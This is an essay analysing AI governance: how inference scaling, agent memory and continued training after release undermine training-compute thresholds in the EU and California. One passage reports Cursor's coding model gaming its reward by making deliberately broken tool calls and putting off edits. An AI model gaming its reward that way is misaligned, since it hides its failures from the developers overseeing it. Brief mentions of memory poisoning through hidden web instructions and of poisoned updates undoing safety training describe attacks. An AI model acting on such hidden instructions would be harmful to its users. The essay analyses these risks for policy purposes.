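Toby Ord saw a problem for compute thresholds soon after the first reasoning models appeared. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) distinguishes the inference a company uses to serve a model from the inference it uses during training.

For deployment, Ord suggests a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth an increase of 0.7 orders of magnitude in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would gain 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude. It would perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its legally counted compute would still be 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold.

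No company could afford to serve every customer that way, but it could do so for a few important tasks. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), in a version revised that October, applies this to stolen weights. A thief who wants to serve millions of people still has to pay for all the inference, so the weights are worth less. Someone who needs only a few good answers about a chemical weapon can afford a lot of computation for each one, so more models become good enough to provide them.

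A developer can also use inference during training, by letting a model work on problems at length, training a new model to reach the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeating the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learnt the board game Go this way. Its final network played at the level of a human professional without search, with a rating of 3,055, and reached 5,185 when it searched through possible moves.

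The EU's count includes this kind of inference, so the model would probably cross the threshold. Ord is concerned about secrecy here, because the Act's duties mostly begin when a model reaches the EU market, and a company could go through several rounds of improvement before then. He wrote in October 2025 that no company had yet been seen to make the full cycle work for language models.

To repair the threshold, Ord suggests covering every model above 10^26 FLOP, plus any model above a lower line, such as 10^24, whose post-training lets it benefit from a lot of inference. This rule would cover OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, at an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but not the smaller gpt-oss-20b, at 5.5 × 10^23. Ord concedes that it would be more complicated and less clear-cut than a single number. He does not discuss a further problem, which is that the extra condition excludes fewer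 models as reasoning training becomes standard, so the rule turns into a plain threshold of 10^24. At the chip price and speed used earlier, a training run of that size costs only about $1.25 million.

Ord's main caveat is that many techniques reach a plateau, after which more inference does not help. Raising the plateau takes research, though companies were making quick progress. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Ord softened his conclusion between the two versions, from "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds to complicating it. He added that models with a lot of training compute benefit from inference too, so the most capable models will probably still be those that use a lot of compute.

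### How much the extra computation helps

Measurements from 2026 show large gains on some tasks and almost none on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave the models much larger token budgets than testers normally allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain when the token budget rose from the top of the usual range to the new limit.

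| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

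The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large. Extra computation more clearly failed to help on HealthBench, where a 600-fold increase made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models, and the two oldest models levelled off first.

The scoring also overstates the benefit of more inference computation for users who cannot check the answers. A run on most of these benchmarks counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, and in half the runs the model received feedback on whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it.

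Attackers can often check a model's output by testing whether the exploit works. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated cyberattacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. There was no sign of a plateau, and the operator needed no special skill.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, roughly thousands for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. A test with a low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks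 first and makes the newest models look weaker than they are.

Each further gain takes much more computation, however. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo ratings like those in chess. Separate, independent attempts provide a baseline. If one side gets one solution and the other gets ten, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the larger side wins with odds of ten to one, which is a lead of 400 Elo points. Using ten times as many tokens on separate attempts therefore always adds 400 points, provided someone can identify the best result. Agents working in one long session kept improving up to the largest budget, but each tenfold increase eventually added less than the one before. Past a certain length, it is better to start new sessions than to extend an old one.

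### How far inference can replace training

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's argument on public benchmark results. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP used 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP used 1.6 million. He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for one order less training, but his token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

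Either figure is close to Ord's rule of thumb. At 1.4 to one, a 10^24 model would need about 16,000 times more inference to match a 10^27 model, compared with Ord's 10,000. The disagreement is over whether that rate holds across three orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla thinks it doesn't, because scores level off in every period he examined and models with more training compute do better at any given inference budget.

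*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that extra inference compute can usually replace at most about two orders of magnitude of training compute, and that this requires two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute. For mathematics and coding, it puts the limit at three to four orders of magnitude, which requires five to six orders more inference compute. Even the lower limit would let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^26.

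Extra inference also helps weaker models least on the hardest tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared the two gpt-oss models, which differ about ninefold in training compute, and found that the larger one scored higher at every setting. The larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one on SciCode, a difficult test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on an easier customer-service test. His data come mostly from exam-style tests and exclude repeated sampling, so they are weak evidence of a ceiling in cybersecurity, where AISI found no ceiling up to 100 million tokens.

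Smaller models have sometimes matched stronger ones by using more computation at the time of use. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that matched o3-mini, a much stronger reasoning model, by repeatedly combining its own attempts. They accept that the base model still limits what this method can achieve, but worry that more and more people can reach a given level of capability with a model that is already available.

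### Could a law count inference?

A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, at two operations per active parameter. A 10-million-token task therefore takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP, and a million such tasks take 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the European threshold. If the developer trained the model on 16 trillion tokens, training took 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and adding those tasks would push the total over it.

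A total that included all the compute used to run a model would mostly measure the model's popularity. Fifty billion everyday answers of 1,000 tokens each would add 10^25 FLOP, while an attacker running a thousand 10-million-token tasks would add only 2 × 10^21. A law that used this total would also lose one of the main advantages of training compute, which is that it can be known when the model is released. With open weights, nobody could know the total later either, because people run the model on their own machines.

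*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance, since developers can trade it against training. One way is to measure the computation used per request instead of the total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* takes as its baseline the computation per request that is normal for a model's size. When developers increase parameters and training tokens in step, a hundredfold increase in training compute means ten times as many parameters, and therefore ten times the inference compute per token. If a developer exceeds the baseline by enough for its model to match one over the threshold, the law would treat its model as over the threshold too.

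This avoids penalising popular models, but regulators would need a way to convert inference compute into equivalent training compute, which depends on the task. They would also have to monitor hundreds of smaller models. Ord's more basic objection is that a training threshold identifies dangerous models, whereas a threshold that includes inference depends on how each person uses them.

In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model, and back the declaration with audit logs. This figure is known at release, but it does not limit the total computation used for a task, because an agent may make hundreds of calls. Anyone running a model with open weights can also ignore the declared maximum.

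Other proposals would monitor inference without counting it toward a threshold. Caputo lists it among the inputs regulators should watch. Goemans and colleagues discuss having cloud companies look for unusual surges, but they doubt that misuse would always stand out from ordinary heavy use, and they see serious privacy problems. *Beyond Training* reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that fifteen already have a basis in existing commercial technology. None would be adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

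### Testing with large budgets

Regulators can avoid counting inference computation if they find out before release what a model can do with a lot of it. The EU's voluntary code for systemic-risk models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), tells providers to consider the computing resources that will foreseeably be available when people use the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), tests must match what potential attackers could do, for example by adjusting the computation allowed.

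A company that can train such a model can afford to test it with large compute budgets. Running the 100-billion-parameter model five times on each of 100 tasks, with 100 million tokens per run, takes 10^22 FLOP, about a thousandth of its training compute. The European Commission does not count evaluation compute toward the threshold, so thorough testing cannot push a model over it.

A test result is still only a lower bound on what a model can do if performance is rising when the test stops. AISI finds that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate in cyber tests, so the last few percentage points require the largest increases in the budget. Some developers' tests for chemical and biological risks allow five attempts per question. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would pass such a test about 5% of the time, but a user who made 500 attempts and could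 recognise a correct answer would almost certainly get one. Cheaper computation and new techniques can also raise performance after release. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest asking what someone with given resources could achieve in a given time, and retesting released models when better techniques appear.

Laws require such tests only for models they already cover. Ord notes that EU regulators could also use capability tests with large inference budgets to identify models of concern, while California's SB 53 would not allow this.

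## Memory and retrieval without changes to the weights

A model that reasons for longer on one task starts the next task no better than before. If the system stores what it learned and reads it again later, the improvement can last, even though the weights stay the same. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, separates an agent's weights, θ, from its stored state, s, which includes its memories and skills. When an agent with frozen weights learns from an experience e, only the stored state changes:

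(θ, s, e) → (θ, s′)

Writing to the store and reading from it are both inference, so they leave the training total unchanged.

### Looking up documents

The simplest store is a collection of documents, which can replace many of a model's parameters. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepMind's RETRO, a language model that uses such a store. The researchers cut a 1.75-trillion-token database into 64-token chunks and indexed them with BERT, an existing language model. After each chunk of a text, RETRO searched the database for similar chunks and used them, along with the text that followed them, to predict what came next. It performed about as well as GPT-3 on the Pile, a varied collection of text, with 25 times fewer parameters.

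The database can also grow after training. RETRO searched 600 billion tokens during training and the full 1.75 trillion during testing. Its predictions improved as the database grew, though some of the gain came from overlap between the database and the test texts.

Retrieval mainly improved RETRO's knowledge. On a test of factual questions, it scored 45.5%, compared with 30.4% for a model of similar size without retrieval. On the mathematics part of the Pile, it did no better than the ordinary model, and Borgeaud and colleagues suspect that the retrieved passages were not helpful there. A passage can supply a missing fact, but the model still has to do the calculation itself.

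### Keeping the whole history in view

An agent can also skip the search and put its whole history into the model's context window. The model then processes that history again for each new task. For Llama 3.1 405B, reading 100,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^16 FLOP, not counting attention. A million such readings would take about 0.2% as much compute as training the model did.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested how much frontier models learn this way. In one of their six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names, and scores higher the fewer queries it needs. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The researchers ran each system with and without its history and calculated

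gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%, because it closes a quarter of the gap to the maximum. The best result was a gain of 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. Specialised memory systems did no better. With GPT-5.4, one of them matched the plain history at about 20%, while another gained only 8.6% and cost more than three times as much to run. The best system learned clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring but hardly at all in poker or epidemiology.

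### Notes and skills

A full history eventually becomes too long for the context, so many agents write shorter notes instead. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a typical cycle. The agent retrieves a relevant skill, such as a written procedure or a piece of code, uses it on the task, and then revises its skill library based on the result.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 simulated bank-customer requests. Every agent could search about 700 policy documents, so any gain was beyond what ordinary retrieval provided. Each agent attempted every request four times. After a failure, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for handling similar situations. The researchers also gave each model the other's finished notes. The table shows the average success rate over the four attempts.

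| Model | No notes | Its own notes | The other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% | 31.4% |

The middle column understates the value of an agent's own notes because it includes first attempts, when the agent had no notes on those requests. By the fourth attempt, Sonnet succeeded on 48 of the 97. Mistral averaged 10.3% when it learned only whether it had succeeded or failed. The researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, and they ran each condition only once.

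The quality of the notes matters a great deal. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that skills curated by people raised agents' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves before attempting a task lowered scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives a smaller average loss of 1.3 points for self-written skills on the same benchmark. Human-written skills don't always help either, and *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports that 39 of 49 public software-engineering skills brought no improvement in another test. Tablan and colleagues' agents may have done better because they wrote their notes after seeing the right answer.

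### Revising the instructions

An agent can also improve its own instructions. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a program that runs a system on a few tasks, then gives a language model the system's reasoning, its score and any error messages. The model uses these to identify what went wrong and rewrite the instructions. If the new version does better on those tasks, the program keeps it as a candidate for further revision. To avoid getting stuck on one approach, the program revises versions that are best on at least one task, as well as the best version overall.

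The researchers compared revising the instructions with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the weights, using the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3 8B, and six benchmarks. Revising the instructions raised the average score by 9.6 points, from 45.2 to 54.9, with about 3,900 attempts per benchmark. Reinforcement learning raised it by 3.7 points with 24,000 attempts. On questions that require combining several documents, revised instructions added 20 points and reinforcement learning added one. But on AIME, a mathematics competition, reinforcement learning added 10.7 points and revised instructions added 4.7.

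Searching for better instructions would add little to a model's training compute even if it counted as training, which a developer could dispute. If each attempt used 10,000 tokens, 3,900 attempts with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used to train Qwen3 8B.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a model's instructions grow into a long "playbook". One copy of the model attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into short entries, which ordinary software adds to the playbook. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as email, this raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. The score still reached 57.2% without the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code had worked. Without such feedback,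 the method sometimes made results worse. For example, accuracy at labelling financial documents fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

Long playbooks cost less to use than their length suggests, because a provider can save the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. In one test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input tokens came from such a cache. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that also revises the procedure for writing the playbook. This method needed 4.8 times fewer attempts than Zhang, Hu and colleagues' method to reach a higher training accuracy.

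### Knowledge or skill?

Stored text can add knowledge, and the bank experiment shows that it can also add procedures, since the agents already had all the policy documents. It is less clear whether stored text can give a model a general skill it lacks. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) compares an agent with notes to a person who consults a diary. The agent may do better with its notes, but without them it is as able as it was on its first day.

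They also prove a limit on learning from stored examples. Suppose a field has 100 basic concepts and an unfamiliar rule for combining any two of them, which gives 4,950 possible pairs. An agent can look up the pairs it has stored. For the others, its frozen model must work out the answer from the examples it retrieves, and succeeds at most a fraction a of the time. To be right on a fraction t of all pairs, the agent must store at least

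(t − a) / (1 − a) × 4,950

pairs. If a is 50% and t is 90%, that is 3,960 pairs. Training that puts the rule into the weights could need far fewer examples if the rule is simple. But if the frozen model can already get 90% of new pairs right from a few examples, the limit disappears. The theorem therefore leaves open how much a particular model can gain from memory. A stronger base model, or a note that states the rule itself, raises a.

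Direct comparisons with fine-tuning have had mixed results. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) found, in a preregistered comparison, that an agent in a simulated physical environment did 23 percentage points better when it retrieved experience as text than when the same experience was trained into its weights. Xu and colleagues cite an opposite result from Yao and colleagues (2026), who found that storing an agent's reflections in its weights worked better, especially on new types of question.

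### Whether the improvement lasts and spreads

Stored experience can become less useful as an agent keeps editing it. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent manage its own memory over 400 steps of grid puzzles, using several models. The table shows the agent's accuracy.

| Model | No memory | Best with memory | After 400 steps |
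|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Another experiment points to rewriting as the cause. GPT-5.4 could solve 19 puzzles without any memory. It then received the correct solutions and updated its notes after each puzzle, and after ten rounds it solved only 53% of them. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19 puzzles. Each rewrite can drop details or merge lessons that should stay separate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw an extreme case with an older method, which cut 18,282 tokens of notes to 122 in one step. The agent then did worse than it had with no notes. Keeping the original records avoids much of this damage, but the records take up more and more space.

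Lessons sometimes carry over to new tasks. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) found that memory from earlier tasks raised scores on new ones by 8.2 to 20.4 points, and did better than repeated attempts that used more tokens. But in the bank experiment, notes on earlier requests did not help agents with requests they had never tried, perhaps because each request depended on a different rule. A lesson can also do harm when misapplied. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves a rule for one kind of programming error while fixing another kind.

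The evidence is mixed on whether the gains from memory keep growing. In *MemGuard* (2026), the advantage of agents with memory widened as they worked through more tasks, but *COUNTERMEM* found that more experience did not always make the stored guidance more useful. Agents also still struggle with long sequences of work. *Continual Learning Exam* sets 120 jobs of five stages each, and an agent must pass one stage to reach the next. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, finished all five stages in 23.3% of the jobs. This score measures overall ability, so it does not show how much of the difficulty comes from poor memory.

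### Identical weights, different abilities

Two copies of Mistral Large have the same weights and training compute, so they fall on the same side of any training-compute threshold. Yet in the bank experiment, one succeeded 6.4% of the time and the other, which had Sonnet's notes, succeeded 28.9% of the time.

Regulators could assess a model alone or together with its memory. The model alone is much easier to assess, because it is the same for everyone and exists before release. But the model acts with its memory, and the combination can have risks that the model alone does not. Xu and colleagues point out that if an agent automatically saves text from untrusted sources, a malicious instruction hidden in a web page could affect its later sessions. A test that starts with an empty memory would not detect this risk.

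A provider could retest its model as a shared store grows, but it could not test the model with notes that customers keep on their own computers. It could still test the model before release with good expert-written skills to estimate what a well-prepared user could achieve, though the estimate would go out of date as people wrote better skills. Davidson, Denain and colleagues warned in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that a wide range of people could develop such add-on techniques.

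Supporters of compute thresholds can reply, as they do for other add-on techniques, that the strongest base models stay ahead when every model gets the same help. The evidence mostly supports this. Qwen3 8B scored 54.9 with revised instructions, slightly above GPT-4.1 Mini's 53.0 without them, but GPT-4.1 Mini reached 65.2 with revised instructions of its own. On the grid puzzles, no other model's best score with memory came close to GPT-5.5's score without it.

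The reply is weaker when a weaker model uses a stronger model's notes. With Sonnet's notes, Mistral did better on the bank requests than Sonnet did without notes. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) moved skill libraries between three models of very different strength, and all 18 transfers improved the receiving model's score, by 2.85 to 50 points. Such transfers resemble distillation but involve no training. The EU counts the compute a provider uses to generate private training data, but would probably not count the compute a stronger model uses to write notes for a weaker one.

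## Models that keep training after release

An agent that keeps notes can improve without any change to its weights. A developer can also go on training the weights while people use the model, so that an experience e changes θ itself:

(θ, s, e) → (θ′, s)

Unlike having a model read and write notes, continuing to train it after release uses training operations, which compute thresholds count. But a model that never stops training has no final total, and current laws can be read as allowing several ways to add up the operations it has used so far.

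### Learning from users

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, already retrains a commercial model on its customers' use of it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens from customers' interactions with the current version of Composer, its coding model, and turns the customers' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights by reinforcement learning and releases the new version if tests show that it hasn't become worse at anything important. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release about 1,750 versions a year.

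The reported gains are modest. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live customers, the share of the model's edits that stayed in customers' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to exploit flaws in how it was scored. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

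One company can keep training a model that another company pre-trained. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor has relied on open-weight models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, although Cursor is now training new models from scratch.

Small models could learn in a similar way on a phone or laptop. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this in 127 runs of up to a year. The model attempted 30 tasks a day, such as buying a product that matched a request. Each night the software trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. The training budget was the same whichever judge made the choice, but the results differed greatly:

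- When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse.
- When a separate model read the users' reactions, it took polite thanks for praise, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training.
- A more careful reader of reactions kept four of five runs close to the best achievable result for two weeks. By day 60, the model was no better than one that judged itself.

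Equal amounts of training compute produced anything from lasting improvement to collapse. Across 97 two-week runs, models that trained on a larger share of failed attempts ended up worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Reading users' reactions carefully doesn't help a model filter out failures if the users don't know the outcome. In a customer-service test where customers could not see whether the agent had done the task, 80% of the examples accepted for training were failures for which customers had thanked it. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may judge outcomes better.

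### Learning during a task

Test-time training works on a much shorter timescale. *CLaaS* (2026), a paper on learning from feedback in deployment, describes it as learning from examples before making a prediction. The model trains for a few steps on the material in a request, answers, and usually discards the changes. The Tiny Recursive Model works this way when it trains on a new puzzle's examples. In 2024, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues used the method on an 8-billion-parameter language model and scored 53% on the public puzzles of the first ARC test.

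Some newer designs build such learning into the model. Titans, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni of Google introduced in 2024, contains a small network that acts as a memory. The network's weights change as the model reads, more after a surprising passage than after a predictable one, and older contents gradually fade. In tests, Titans could find facts in texts of more than 2 million tokens. Nested Learning, which Behrouz and colleagues presented in 2025, extends the idea by treating a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds, some updating every few tokens and others rarely. The researchers tested both designs on models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than frontier models.

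In SEAL, or self-adapting language models (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model writes its own training material. It reads a passage, writes out what follows from it, and trains on the result, while reinforcement learning rewards the kinds of writing that help most. The model answered questions about the passages without seeing the text, and its accuracy was 33.5% after training on the passages alone and 47.0% with SEAL. But later updates damaged what the model had learned from earlier ones, and testing each candidate update took 30 to 45 seconds.

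Weights can change without training in the usual sense. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model used its graded answers to work out why it had failed, then edited the weights responsible. Its accuracy on unseen problems rose by 6.6 points. Because the method needs only forward passes, it could look like ordinary use of the model in hardware records. In the one model family compared by size, only the largest model improved itself. The smaller ones either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

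### Forgetting and lost test results

Goemans and colleagues say that today's language models are largely static because of forgetting. When a model learns a new task, the updates can overwrite weights that an old task depended on. *CLaaS* cites earlier research finding that larger language models forget more. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, or by training a small adapter and leaving the main weights unchanged.

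*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes forgetting by "collision", in which a few strongly conflicting updates do concentrated damage, from forgetting by "erosion", in which many individually weak conflicts add up. A long series of updates can also change how well the model learns from the next one. A model that answers wrongly may still retain some of the relevant knowledge. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching Qwen3 models twenty facts in sequence. Some facts that a model no longer used in its answers were still detectable in the probabilities it assigned.

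Each update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning in deployment is "loss of certification" rather than chip time, because benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one particular set of weights. It proposes a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays the same. That might preserve the certification, but a regulator who checked only the file would miss the learning. Goemans and colleagues warn that a model safe at release could accidentally lose its safety training or learn harmful behaviour from users who deliberately feed it bad data.

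### A model that crosses after 333 days

Suppose a developer releases a model with 100 billion active parameters after 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, or about 13.3 trillion tokens. It then trains the model on 10 billion tokens a day. A company on Cursor's five-hour schedule would get close to that with 2 billion tokens per cycle. By the 6ND formula, each day adds

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 6 × 10^21 FLOP

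About 174 H100 chips could run the updates at the speed Meta achieved, for roughly $7,500 a day at Heim and Koessler's price. The model's total training compute passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 333 days, by which point the developer has spent about $2.5 million on updates. After about 444 days, the updates have used a third as much compute as the original training. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take 42 years to reach at this rate.

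If only training before release counts, the model never crosses any of these thresholds. After ten years of updates, the total counted under the law would still be 8 × 10^24 FLOP, although the developer would have used nearly three times that amount for further training.

### What counts in Europe

Recital 111's words "prior to deployment" support this narrow reading, while the European Commission's guidelines count compute over a model's whole lifecycle. The guidelines' reading is stronger when a provider releases updated versions, because all the training in a new version took place before that version was deployed. Treating each version as a new model would not change the total, because the Commission also counts the compute behind any existing weights that go into a new model. To stop the count at 8 × 10^24, the provider would have to argue that "deployment" means the first release and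 that later training doesn't count.

Even under the lifecycle reading, the daily figure is uncertain. The guidelines count the compute used to generate private training data, even if the provider discards the data, but not the compute used to serve customers. In Cursor's kind of training, the same computation does both, because the model's answers to customers become its training data. If generating the 10 billion training tokens counts, each day adds 8 × 10^21 FLOP and the model crosses the threshold after 250 days. If the provider picks those tokens from 100 billion that the model processed for customers, and all of them count as generated data, it crosses after only 77 days. The provider could object that it would have answered the customers anyway.

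Test-time training raises a similar problem. It uses training operations, but the changes it makes to the model may disappear after each answer. Adding up these operations across all requests would mostly measure how many people use the model, just as counting inference operations would.

It is also unclear when the two-week period for notifying the Commission begins. A developer with a fixed plan of 10 billion tokens a day can predict on the day of release that its model will cross the threshold eleven months later, whereas one that decides each month whether to continue may not know until shortly before. Regulators also need the daily records. Erben and colleagues suggest excusing providers from detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of a model's total compute. In this example, the updates reach 20% on day 333, the same day the model crosses the threshold, so the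 exemption would cover every update until then.

If an outside company does the training, the one-third rule applies. From day 333 to day 444, the modified model's total is above 10^25 FLOP, but the company has not yet used enough compute to become its provider, and the original developer's model remains at 8 × 10^24 FLOP. On this reading, nobody has to notify the Commission during those 111 days. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original total has a much lower limit, a third of 10^23 FLOP, which it would reach in less than six days.

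The guidelines also do not specify whether successive modifications add up. One day's training uses 0.075% of the original compute. If each daily version counts as a separate modification, none will come near a third of that compute.

### What counts in California

SB 53 is clearer because its definition, on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The word "other" suggests that all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts, however small the amount. A developer could instead argue that the law covers only material changes and that no single day's update is material, even though a year of updates adds 27% to the original compute. Edits that a model makes to its own weights without training would probably count only if they were material.

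For a model already above 10^26 operations, the more pressing question is when an update requires a new transparency report. The statute, in AGORA's copy, requires one for a "substantially modified version". Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide what qualifies, but the statute doesn't specify which earlier version to compare with. A developer that compares each version with the one from five hours earlier may never find a substantial change, even though small changes will eventually add up to a substantial difference from the last version it reported on.

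### Ways to count training that never ends

The table applies different counting rules to the same model two years after release. It assumes that the original training took three months, and that any copies start from the released weights and share the 10 billion daily tokens equally.

| Counting rule | FLOP counted after two years | When the count passes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Training before release only | 8 × 10^24 | Never |
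| Lifetime sum | 1.24 × 10^25 | Day 333 |
| Sum since the last assessment, assessed yearly | at most 2.2 × 10^24 | Never |
| Rolling 12-month window | 2.2 × 10^24 | Never |
| Lifetime sum for each of 1,000 copies | 8.004 × 10^24 | After about 913 years |
| Lifetime sum pooled over 1,000 copies | 1.24 × 10^25 | Day 333 |

A lifetime sum of training compute is simple, and a developer cannot avoid it by splitting training into small updates. But the sum can only rise, so any model that keeps training eventually crosses the threshold, whether or not it improves. At a tenth of the pace, the example model would still cross in about nine years, even if its updates only replaced old news with new. Kongsilp's self-judging models would have added to their totals every night as their performance fell.

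EU law partly addresses this objection by letting a provider contest the presumption. California has no such procedure, but at this pace the model would take 42 years to reach the state's threshold. A developer nearing the EU threshold could also restart the count by distilling its updated model into a new one, because the compute used to train the updated model would not count toward the new model's total.

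A regulator could decide when to test a model again by counting the training compute used since its last assessment. This count cannot show whether the model belongs in the regulated class, because it returns to zero after each assessment. In the example, a limit of one-third of the original compute would mean a new assessment every 444 days, and a limit of 5% would mean one every 67 days. The rule would need to define an adequate assessment, or developers could reset the count with a cursory one.

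The strongest objection is that a harmful change may need very little compute. Three of Kongsilp's runs collapsed after a single night, and a few poisoned examples might undo safety training long before the count reached 5%. Regulators could instead require tests at fixed times, or whenever the model's behaviour changes noticeably. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that developers can describe scheduled retraining ahead of time in a regulatory plan, because it needs testing at predictable intervals. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that the AI Act already renews a provider's duties after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system, a separate category from general-purpose models. It suggests that developers of other AI systems could adopt the same approach voluntarily.

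A rolling window counts only recent training, such as the past 12 months. It would pick out models that are learning fast, but not a model that had merely trained slowly for decades. Its main fault is that old operations drop out of the count while the abilities they produced remain. With a 12-month window, the count for the example model peaks at about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP on day 275, then falls as the original training drops out. With a two-year window, the model crosses the threshold on day 333 but falls back below it around day 662, when it may be more capable than ever. In California, by contrast, a company that qualifies as a frontier developer for a model keeps its duties for that model even if its later compute use drops, according to Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers*.

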